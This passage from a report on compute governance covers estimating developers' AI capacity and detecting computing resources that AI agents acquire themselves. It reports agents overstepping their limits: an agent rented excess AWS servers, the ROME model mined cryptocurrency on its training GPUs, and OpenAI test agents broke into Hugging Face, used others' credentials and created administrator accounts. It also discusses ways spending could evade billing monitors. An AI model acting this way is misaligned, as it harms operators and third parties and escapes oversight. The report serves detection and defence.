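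Other estimates are similar. Peterson estimates that Anthropic started the year with 2 gigawatts. In a leaked memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses this figure with some caution because OpenAI is a competitor, and converts it to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Its figure for OpenAI is 1.74 million, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

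The most useful number in the filing for tracking growth may be the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That is about four times Anthropic's annualized spending in the first half of 2026. The comparison doesn't require guessing prices per gigawatt, although higher prices could account for some of the increase. An outsider could therefore tell in November 2026 that Anthropic's capacity was likely to grow several times over within a year.

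Some growth does not appear in earlier lists of commitments. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times, but in the third quarter of 2026 demand outran supply and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity. Commitments can also shrink. The SpaceXAI contract is the largest by yearly cost, and Anthropic will soon be able to leave it at three months' notice.

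Cash payments can also understate the rent a developer owes. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic may cover some of its Broadcom rent with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. Rent covered this way wouldn't appear in a record of cash payments.

All of this depends on Anthropic's decision to go public. OpenAI has filed confidentially and won't list its shares in 2026, so outsiders still have to rely on its suppliers and on what it chooses to announce.

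### Cooling towers and diesel generators

Contracts show what a developer has been promised, and Epoch AI uses overhead images of data centres to check whether it has been built. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans, backup generators along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, and commercial images are sharp enough to count the fans.

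Cooling equipment has to carry away the heat the chips produce, so its capacity gives an estimate of their power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which implies about 212 megawatts.

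Permits are most useful early in a project, when there is little to photograph. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Cleanview, which tracks power projects for data centres, found that these permits often list turbine models and capacities that press releases omit. But plans change after the permit, and the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use, so counting generators can underestimate their power demand.

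Estimating the number of chips from a site's power requires guessing which chips it uses. Epoch AI usually infers this from the owner and the date, assuming that chips start running about three months after their sale. Based on its figures, 100 megawatts would run about 69,000 H100s or 48,000 of the newer GB200s, but those GB200s would do the work of about 121,000 H100s. Guessing the wrong chip can therefore cause a larger error in the estimate of computing power than miscounting a fan.

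Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure 80 per cent of the time. It has also made larger mistakes, such as initially estimating the power of one building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

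Coverage is a bigger problem than measurement. Epoch AI estimates that its database included 46 per cent of the world's operating AI capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, which makes Anthropic's compute harder to track. Publicity helps with Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana, which is widely reported to be for Anthropic, but the tenants of many other sites are secret. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

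Import records provide some information about growth abroad, as they did for Megaspeed in Malaysia, but much less about a data centre in Indiana.

### Estimates that met a disclosure

Outside estimates deserve more trust if they hold up when the real figure comes out, and there are a few such cases.

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 cloud spending at $6.8 billion, with a range of $5.7 to $8.2 billion. The draft prospectus later showed $7.3 billion for computing capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The estimate was about 7 per cent too low, but the prospectus figure was well within its range. This reflects well on the journalists who reported the original number and supports the part of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that depends on that number.

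Chip sales are harder to estimate from public records. Epoch AI splits NVIDIA's AI computing revenue among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 per cent too high for Hopper and 15 per cent too low for Blackwell. Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

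That match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. According to Epoch AI's changelog, fixing a bug pushed the Hopper estimate above NVIDIA's figure, and the researchers then raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the estimate almost back to its earlier value. They also tuned the cooling model on the reference data they later compared it with. Both are reasonable ways to improve a model, but because of them, the reported errors probably understate how wrong it could be about a chip or building with no published figure. NVIDIA is also easier to estimate than other chipmakers. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the researchers are most confident in their NVIDIA figures and least confident in those for Trainium.

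Estimates from two different methods can also be checked against each other. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity in gigawatts over several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 based on those figures, and 1.64 million based on its reported spending. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. An error of a third is tolerable when asking whether OpenAI quadrupled its capacity in a year, but too large for checking compliance with a legal limit.

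### Fifty-six chips in Chinese tenders

Public bodies publish tenders for what they want to buy, and often publish who won the contract. These records reveal purchases that suppliers would rather keep private.

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, read Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips in that period, for 11.9 million renminbi (about $1.7 million). The chips often appeared as a few lines in a large order with many products and vendors, and the sale was often handled by regional resellers with no established licence to sell NVIDIA products.

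The stated purposes sound harmless. A state research institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform", and Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. A search of tender titles for "AI chips" would find neither record. The Shanghai tender had not yet been awarded, so it is evidence only that the university wanted the chips.

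Fifty-six chips are very few by the standards of frontier AI. If all of them were H100s and worked together at 40 per cent utilization, they would take about 14 years to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU's notification duty begins. The count is a minimum for one type of buyer, so it doesn't measure total smuggling into China, where the leading private developers have no obligation to publish tenders. Dividing 56 by an assumed detection rate would produce a large total with no evidence to support it.

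The study shows that Chinese institutions with public duties could still order restricted chips openly more than three years after the first controls. It also gives investigators names to follow up, but it doesn't show how the chips reached China. American companies could lawfully sell the A800 to China until October 2023, so a reseller offering two of them in 2025 may have had old stock.

*China’s Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes similar earlier tenders, including a Guangdong institute buying ten H100s in April 2024 and a military purchasing department seeking a server with eight in January 2025. It also describes Huazhong University of Science and Technology buying computing services instead of hardware, including 43 "unit months" of H800s for training models over two years. Whatever the unit was, that is fewer than two running continuously. The tender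 lists the purpose, the chip and the amount of use in one document, which is more detail than Anthropic's investors get.

### Capacity belongs to a company, training to a model

Public records can show that an organisation has a great deal of computing power, and often that it will soon have more, but not which model will use it. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't publish how it decides to divide it. Developers who release their models for anyone to download don't disclose much more. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that few details of the training hardware were public.

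The accounts show roughly how spending splits between training and serving, which a chip order can't show. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use took at most another $640 million, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

This sets an upper limit on the compute used to train any single model. Spending on everything except paid serving was $6.57 billion. If all of it had gone into one training run at $1.70 per H100-hour, the lowest contract price mentioned earlier, it would have paid for about 5.6 × 10^27 operations in six months. Using 8-bit numbers might double that. The largest real run was probably far smaller. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

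An overseer can learn little about a particular Claude model from a ceiling that high. It is more than fifty times the 10^26 threshold in California's law, so Anthropic could have trained several models above the threshold in those six months, or one, or none. Epoch AI's data on chip users doesn't narrow this down, because its estimates cover whole developers, not individual closed models such as those released in 2026. An overseer who needs the training total for one of those models has to get it from the developer or from the job records of whoever ran the machines.

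## How to detect resources acquired by an AI system itself

An AI system that acquired computing power on its own would probably start with far too little to appear in a prospectus or building permit. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour, a server with eight H100s costs about $526 a day. If a developer spends $10 million a month on cloud services, one such server would raise its bill by about 0.16 per cent. The charge would appear in the billing records, but someone would still have to work out that no person had requested the server.

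### Four routes and whose books they appear in

An AI agent can gain resources by spending within its authority, diverting capacity its developer already pays for, using someone else's account, or opening its own.

| Route | Whose books it appears in | What the entry looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Spending within its authority | The cloud bill of whoever gave the agent access | An ordinary charge by a permitted user |
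| Diverting capacity already paid for | The developer's job, power and network logs, but no purchasing record | The usual number of chip-hours |
| Using someone else's account | The account owner's bill and the provider's logs | Ordinary use by the account owner |
| Opening its own account | The provider's customer file and the payment company's records | A small new customer |

Authority here means what the agent's login permits, which may be much more than the person who granted it had in mind.

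A developer can check its own records for overspending and diversion. If its agent uses an outsider's account or opens a new one, the charges appear in someone else's records, so the developer has to rely on its network logs or a report from the victim.

### A $6,531 bill for a network scan

In May 2026, an agent with access to its operator's AWS account ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. The fullest account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026). On 9 May the agent asked the volunteers behind DN42, a hobbyist computer network, to register it so that it could index the network. It told them that it couldn't write code in the project's repository without its user's explicit permission, but it apparently didn't need permission to rent servers.

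InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) and other services. The agent then ran the same set-up instructions repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of everything. People who discussed the case online estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

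Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes a message the operator posted on DN42's code site. In it, the operator reported stopping the agent and complained of the cost and "much charges on card". An email to DN42's mailing list about an hour later gave the amount and asked for donations. Kelly points out that outsiders can't readily check either message, so the case rests on Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's statements.

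All the charges were on the operator's own bill, which makes this the easiest kind of acquisition to find in billing records, but the operator learned of them from a card payment. According to InfoQ, AWS's billing data and the budget alerts that rely on it can be up to 24 hours behind. But AWS's activity log records server launches within minutes. The bill averaged about $272 an hour, so an operator who had reacted to a launch alert within half an hour might have lost around $136, and probably less, because the costs grew as the copies multiplied.

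The servers were general-purpose machines without accelerators, so an overseer who counted only GPU-hours would have recorded nothing. The agent had an assigned task and badly overestimated what the task required. It doesn't seem to have been acquiring servers for their own sake. Overestimating a task's needs is a more ordinary failure than an AI system gathering resources for later use, but the first day's bill could look the same in both cases.

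### Mining on GPUs already paid for

A team at Alibaba trained an AI model called ROME to write software and carry out other tasks with computer tools. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during training, ROME used some of the GPUs assigned to it to mine cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks called for. The team found out because a firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers. They traced the traffic to ROME by comparing the times of the alerts with the training records.

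Purchasing records could not have revealed the cryptocurrency mining, because nobody bought anything. A bill for rented GPUs wouldn't have helped either, because a training job that has 64 GPUs for a day is billed for 1,536 GPU-hours whether the chips are training a model, mining or idle.

Records of how busy the chips are can be misleading, although they seem more promising. *Let It Flow* describes a training system in which demand for GPUs peaks just after each model update, when thousands of new practice attempts begin, then falls, leaving many GPUs underused while a few long attempts finish. To waste less time, the system keeps moving chips between practice and training. Because usage normally varies so much, a busy chip in a quiet period wouldn't attract much attention, and cryptocurrency mining might even make the cluster look better used.

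Comparing the chips' power use with their output would be more useful. Suppose a group of GPUs normally completes 1,000 practice attempts an hour at full power. If it completes 900 an hour one day while drawing the same power, some of the capacity could have gone to cryptocurrency mining, or the attempts might have been longer.

The firewall could detect the mining because mining software usually has to communicate with machines outside the data centre. An agent that diverted the same GPUs to run extra copies of itself might not need an outside connection. In that case, the developer would have to examine the programs running on its own chips.

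### Four accounts that belonged to other people

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they gained access and broke into parts of Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them solve the tests. They also used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts elsewhere.

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* lists four such accounts on four services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, another for storage, and two only to read what was there. So only two of the four gave them resources. The agents also used public tools such as code-paste and screenshot sites, as The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports, and on sites like these there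 may be no account to bill.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from 9 to 13 July the agents kept credentials, software and responses from other services in an account that belonged to a user of a company the report calls "Organization 1". The report also says one agent took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to pass on requests. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

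Any charge for this storage or computing would have gone to the accounts' owners, and it would have been tiny. One of the larger files the agents downloaded was 731 megabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it for a month would cost about 1.5 cents, which is too low a threshold for a useful billing alert.

The agents also created load balancers, which cloud companies usually charge for, in OpenAI's own cloud account. They created 22 administrator accounts as well, which staff later removed. Internal administrator accounts are normally free, so they wouldn't appear on an invoice, but they may give an agent control of machines that do.

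OpenAI found this activity after a security tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions on 19 July, six days after the agents' last reported use of the storage account. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to this activity on 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there had been earlier signs. On 27 June, the security tool flagged agents probing the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by agents made an internal software server unavailable. Staff found an unauthorised user account on it and took it offline, but OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI therefore had records of the agents exceeding their limits well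 before the break-in, and a more detailed cloud bill probably wouldn't have changed its response.

### How fast charges rise when people steal access

The best evidence on how long victims take to notice stolen computing comes from thefts by human criminals, who steal access to a company's cloud account and run AI models at its expense. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking", after large language models. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published a report on it on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. None of the thefts described here involved an AI system acting on its own behalf.

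Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes findings that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before the thieves lost access. In the fastest case, described in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, a thief made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or roughly $2 per request and about $125,000 an hour. A daily usage report might reach the victim only after such a theft was over.

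Large charges can build up just as quickly at small companies. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys.

Some of the thieves' methods would also make an AI system's spending harder to spot. Help Net Security reports that one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts, and that another intruder disguised an account as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who kept creating and deleting accounts while checking the victim's billing page. Anyone reviewing that company's usage by account would have found many small users instead of one large one.

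However, thieves often leave a record before they run up a charge. In several incidents Mandiant investigated, the intruders switched on the victim's AI services, which had been off. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* summarises an earlier Google report, from September 2026, in which an intruder asked the cloud company to raise the victim's GPU quota (the limit on how many GPUs an account may run) and then started several large machines. Like a purchase order, a quota request comes before the buyer uses the capacity. Few companies need to raise their GPU quota often, so someone could reasonably read every request.

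Monitors may get little warning. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a theft in May 2026 in which the intruder first had to obtain permission to use the AI models. The stolen account then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until automatic limits slowed it down.

These cases probably overstate how fast an AI system would spend. Criminals who resell stolen access earn more the faster they use it, and they expect the victim to cut them off. An AI system trying to keep a copy of itself running would have reason to use little so that it could run longer. Companies are also more likely to call in investigators after a large bill, so the thefts that Mandiant sees may be larger than average. If victims can overlook charges until they reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, a $526-a-day server could probably run unnoticed for weeks in a large company's account.

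### Could an AI system open its own account?

No AI system in the incidents above became a cloud provider's customer in its own name. To do that, it would need an identity the provider accepts and a way to pay.

The DN42 agent tried to join a network, but the volunteers refused to do the paperwork for it. According to Lan Tian, a different agent had submitted a correct registration request about two months earlier, at its operator's instruction, although its network never went live. After the May incident, DN42 adopted a rule that only real people may participate. A commercial cloud company could adopt the same rule, but it would have to distinguish people from software among a very large number of applicants.

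*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the separate abilities an AI system would need to copy itself, including obtaining money and computing capacity. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models could set up servers at cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. The institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

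That conclusion is now old. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put models' success rate on tests of this kind at about 5 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2025. Neither publication covers the models released in 2026, so it would be unwise to assume that identity checks still stop the best ones. The tests may also overstate what models can do, because a model that can pass each task separately may still fail when it has to do all of them in order, and real providers and banks may notice things that a test doesn't include.

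An AI system might also avoid identity checks by paying a reseller that doesn't make any. Help Net Security describes an underground service called Jet Night that offers supposedly unlimited use of leading AI models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers believe the price is only possible because the service runs on stolen keys. If they are right, the customer would make only a small payment to the reseller, and the usage would appear on the bill of an unrelated company whose keys were stolen.

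### One identity and one budget for each agent

Billing records are much more useful if the developer can tell which agent caused a charge. At OpenAI, many research jobs shared a credential for the internal software server, so a log of actions under that credential alone doesn't identify the agent. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs after the July outage.

InfoQ recommends giving each agent's work its own cloud account. AWS bills have separate fields for the account that pays and the account that uses a service, so the developer can still pay one invoice while seeing what each agent spends. The developer should also name a person responsible for each account, so that somebody knows it is their job to explain, for example, a $300 charge on an account with a budget of $20 a day.

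The agent's credentials should expire quickly and cover only the services it needs. The DN42 operator's AWS key was due to expire the following week, but the agent needed only a day. The agency with the $14,000 bill had planned to use Haiku, an inexpensive Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100, but its key gave the thieves access to every model on the service.

### Caps on machines as well as money

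A hard spending cap stops spending when an account reaches its limit, but many budget tools only send a warning or act on billing data that is hours old. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026) describes customers' claims that Google's systems automatically raised their spending limits to as much as $100,000, despite caps they had set. A developer could test its own cap with a small amount before relying on it.

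Budgets can also miss a charge because of where the provider records it. An AWS customer who used Claude learned of a $30,000 charge from the invoice, according to The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place*. AWS had listed the spending under Marketplace purchases, where the customer might not have thought to look.

Limits on what an agent can start don't depend on billing data at all. They also allow a developer to calculate the largest possible charge in advance:

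maximum charge = machines allowed × price per machine-hour × hours until someone checks

If an agent is allowed to run at most four servers at $0.50 an hour each, and someone checks the account once a day, the agent can spend at most $48 on servers between checks. For services that charge by the request, such as access to an AI model, a limit on requests per minute caps spending in a similar way.

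A spending cap that satisfies the finance department may still be too loose for safety. A limit of $600 a day, which may seem small to a large company, would pay for an eight-GPU server running around the clock, and a few GPUs may be enough to run a copy of a leading model. If an agent's work doesn't require GPUs, its account should block them whatever the budget. InfoQ notes that AWS customers can already block expensive types of machine, and that the DN42 agent's request would have failed under such a rule.

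### Human approval for new commitments

Human approval is more practical when limited to actions that increase the resources an agent can use later, such as opening an account, signing a contract, reserving capacity, raising a quota or switching on a new paid service. These actions are fairly rare, whereas requiring approval for everything an agent does would defeat the purpose of having one. The approver can ask what the extra capacity is for before anyone pays for it.

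The approval has to come from a system the agent can't control. An approval recorded under an administrator's name is weak evidence if agents can create administrator accounts, as OpenAI's did. A separate device held by the approver would be harder for an agent to get around. The approval should also have a number, which could go in the purchase order field of the cloud bill so that staff can search for unapproved charges.

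Resale and automation make human approval of compute commitments more important. On a market such as SF Compute, where customers can leave buying and selling to software, a developer should treat the capacity level it sets as the commitment and require a person to approve any increase.

### Matching jobs to approved projects every day

A daily comparison can find capacity that nobody has accounted for. Suppose Fjord Models, the fictional developer, has 64 GPUs for a project that uses agents. It would then have to account for 1,536 GPU-hours a day.

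| What the job records show | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Approved training job | 1,280 |
| Approved tests | 160 |
| Jobs with no project | 72 |
| Idle | 24 |
| Total | 1,536 |

The 72 unexplained GPU-hours are equivalent to three GPUs running all day. An engineer may have forgotten to label a job. But if an agent's account started the jobs and no person asked for them, Fjord has found a diversion within a day, even though its cloud bill was as expected.

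This check would probably have missed ROME's mining, because the agent was mining during its training. The training job had a project and an approval, and the mining hours would have been among the 1,280. To find such diversion, Fjord would also have to check which programs ran in a sample of approved jobs and which outside machines they contacted. That takes more work than matching labels and exposes more of the researchers' work, so it is easier for a developer to do internally than for a cloud company to do to its customers.

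The comparison also can't cover an account that belongs to someone outside Fjord. Fjord could instead check its network logs each day for connections to storage and computing services that no approved job uses. The account's owner can match charges to projects, and is more likely to notice a charge that doesn't match if the account usually has little activity.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

All these checks depend on complete logs. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator control of the internal software server and could run their own commands on it. If that server had held the only copy of its activity log, investigators would have had little reason to trust the log. Developers should therefore continuously copy logs to a separate system that no agent has credentials for.

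The cloud provider produces the bill, so an AI agent working from the customer's account should find it as hard to falsify as the customer would. The activity log is available sooner, but an agent with full control of the account may be able to switch it off. A developer can set an alert for any interruption in the log and compare the log with the bill a day later. If the bill includes a server but the log doesn't show anyone starting it, part of the log is missing, and the developer should find out who could have removed it.

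## When to act on a record and what to do

Most oddities in bills and export filings have innocent explanations. Whether an overseer should act on one, and how forcefully, depends on how often that warning sign is wrong and how much harm a mistaken response would do.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that makes someone look more closely at a customer.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
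|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | More than 12 million TPP | Any very large customer, including a new one | Orders split among sellers |
| Growth rate | Capacity doubles within a year | A sudden build-up | Slow growth; new customers with no history |
| Mismatch with declared purpose | A customer that said it was serving users starts a training run | A change of plan, or a careless lie | Vague purposes, and lies that fit the usage |
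| Gap between two records | An operator received 10,250 chips and lists 10,000 | Missing or undeclared hardware | Errors in both records; purchases in neither |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to apply. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below or far above their threshold, so few innocent companies would be near it. That was plausible for a threshold at the scale of GPT-4, but it is less so for BIS's limit of 12 million TPP, since many companies can afford $18 million a year in rent.

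A growth trigger needs a minimum size. A customer that goes from 8 GPUs to 80 has grown tenfold but is still too small to matter, while OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, which is ordinary growth at the frontier. A customer can also avoid the trigger by growing slowly. One that adds 5 per cent a month grows by 80 per cent a year, so it never sets off a rule based on doubling within a year, but after three years it has almost six times its original capacity.

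Growth can also show up across a group of customers when no single customer has crossed a threshold. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggested that the Commerce Department ask cloud companies every six months how much computing capacity they had contracted to each region. A jump in small rentals by Chinese companies could mean that developers were splitting their orders, or that they were moving minor jobs to rented chips to free their own for training.

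The mismatch trigger depends on how specific the customer's declaration is. Almost any record is consistent with a declaration of "AI research", so a provider should ask for the number of chips, the dates and whether the customer plans to train a model.

A gap between two records is probably the best of the four for catching a dishonest customer, who would have to falsify both records to avoid it. Such comparisons may soon become easier in Malaysia, whose trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A site that imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 12.5 megawatts when they are all in use. If it draws 6 megawatts for months, many of the chips are idle, still in boxes or somewhere else.

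### How a fixed amount ages

A fixed limit tends to become both too strict and too lax. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, renting BIS's 12 million TPP for a year will cost about $4.5 million in four or five years, and many more ordinary businesses will reach the limit. Better methods will also let customers below the limit do more. At the slower of Barnett's two rates, a training run that stays under the limit two years from now could match one nine times as large today. Raising the limit would spare the ordinary businesses, but catching the more capable models would require lowering it.

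The unit of the limit also matters. Under a limit of 750 chips, a customer whose chips are 2.5 times as fast as an H100 could have 2.5 times the capacity of a customer with H100s. A limit of 12 million TPP would allow it only 300 of the faster chips.

BIS has already changed its limit once. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception in the abandoned Diffusion Rule that let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The 2026 limit is less than half that. It covers available capacity rather than annual shipments, but WilmerHale expects it to affect more companies.

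*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt very large training runs and that an expert panel regularly revise the compute threshold. The panel would adjust it when a new model matched the performance of earlier ones with less compute. The paper also proposes a large safety margin, because capability tests are imprecise. In the EU, the European Commission can already update the AI Act's FLOP threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

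### False alarms among 2,000 customers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator monitors 2,000 large customers, 5 of which are concealing something. Its test catches 80 per cent of the customers that are concealing something and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

real cases flagged = 5 × 0.80 = 4

innocent customers flagged = 1,995 × 0.05 ≈ 100

Fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged customers are concealing anything, even though the test isn't especially bad. Concealment is so rare that a small error rate among honest customers produces far more flags than the real cases do.

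Suppose the regulator has a second record, such as power readings, with the same error rates and no connection to the first. The fractions in the table are averages over many repetitions.

| Who gets flagged | Real cases, out of 5 | Innocent customers | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers that fail on the first record | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Customers that fail on both records | 3.2 | 5 | 39% |
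| Customers that fail on either record | 4.8 | 195 | 2% |

Acting only when a customer fails on both records removes 95 of the 100 false alarms and misses about one real case. The second check also adds little work, because the regulator needs the second record only for the 104 customers that failed on the first.

The improvement depends on the records being independent. Suppose 40 of the 100 innocent customers failed the first check because they were moving into new buildings, where half-installed servers also distort power readings. All 40 would fail the power check too, along with about 3 of the other 60. The regulator would then flag 43 innocent customers and about 3 real cases, so only about 7 per cent of the flags would be real.

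These ratios help decide how severe a response can be. Acting on every customer that failed on the first record makes sense only if stopping one real case prevents more than 25 times the harm that the action does to one innocent customer. For customers that failed on both records, the figure is about 1.6. An email with a few questions easily meets the 25-times threshold, but shutting down a customer's cluster often doesn't. A regulator could therefore question customers that fail on either record, and consider a hold or a suspension only for those that fail on both.

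### From a question to a stopped training run

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for ambiguous findings under an international agreement, from a request for clarification up to switching off data centres during an investigation. The table applies the same idea to purchases, mostly under current law.

| Step | Who can take it | Time available | Harm if mistaken | How the customer can object |
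|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the buyer | Seller, provider or regulator | Often months before delivery; any time during a rental | Small, though it warns a dishonest customer | By answering |
| Demand documents | BIS, from companies under export rules; European Commission, from developers; a seller whose contract allows it | The same, minus the weeks an answer takes | Legal costs, exposed trade secrets | Ask for a narrower request, or go to court |
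| Inspect | A seller with audit rights; officials with local permission | Until someone moves the chips | Disruption and exposed secrets | Dispute the scope, supervise the visit |
| Hold a delivery | Seller; BIS, by requiring a licence | Until loading, perhaps two hours after the export filing | An empty building, a lost sale | Supply the missing facts, or apply for a licence |
| Cap or suspend capacity | Provider | Any time during the rental | Lost work, and users without a service | Complain to the provider, or sue under the contract |
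| Notify a regulator | Seller, provider or employee | Any time | Suspicion that may outlast the explanation | Often not at all, if the customer doesn't know |
| Stop a training run | Developer; provider, if the chips are rented | Weeks or months, until training ends | Delay, idle chips and staff | Usually only afterwards |

Asking questions can alert a customer who is hiding something, and the customer could then copy a trillion-parameter model elsewhere in under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An investigator who suspects theft, or suspects that an AI system is acting without permission, should save the logs before asking anything.

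If the answer is unconvincing, Baker and colleagues would focus checks on the suspicious site, for instance by testing a larger random sample of its chips. They note that the expense of such an investigation gives customers a reason to keep their records in order. They would also let the parties treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so that nobody could avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

A delivery hold often starts with the seller, for example when a data centre won't answer the questions about its customers that the Remote Access Rule requires.

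Suspending capacity gets expensive quickly. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the 10,000 H100s that the invented developer Fjord rents cost about $658,000 a day. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so a short interruption delays the run but doesn't force them to start over. If the chips are serving the public, users lose the service immediately. A provider worried about a customer's growing use of compute can avoid most of this harm by freezing the customer at its present capacity while it investigates.

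A provider can notify a regulator at any stage, and if a purchase is large and unexplained, it should probably do so before suspending anyone. Notification comes late in the table because the provider can't control what the regulator does next.

None of the American laws described earlier gives an agency clear power to stop a domestic training run. For chips that a developer owns, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose hardware that would enforce a limit on operations or let authorities shut down large clusters remotely, but they acknowledge that some of this hardware isn't ready. Baker and colleagues worry about abuse of systems that both monitor and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

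Customers need a quick way to object, especially to a suspension. Courts are slow, and their power to review export-control decisions is limited. Suspensions could be set to expire after, say, 72 hours unless a second official who had not worked on the case confirmed them.

Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a country from committing many small violations that nobody can prove. Applying such penalties to companies is hard to defend. In the invented example, even with two records, they would fall on five innocent customers for every three guilty ones.

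### Holding a delivery or suspending a rental

Egan and Heim argue that controlling cloud access is more precise than controlling chip sales, and they are right about rented capacity. A provider could reduce Fjord from 10,000 chips to 5,000 at noon and restore the other 5,000 that evening, while a seller can only decide how many chips to ship and when.

Officials may also have months to consider a delivery hold, which takes effect before the customer has trained anything on the chips. A suspension, by contrast, only stops further work, so it comes too late if the customer has already finished a model and copied it elsewhere.

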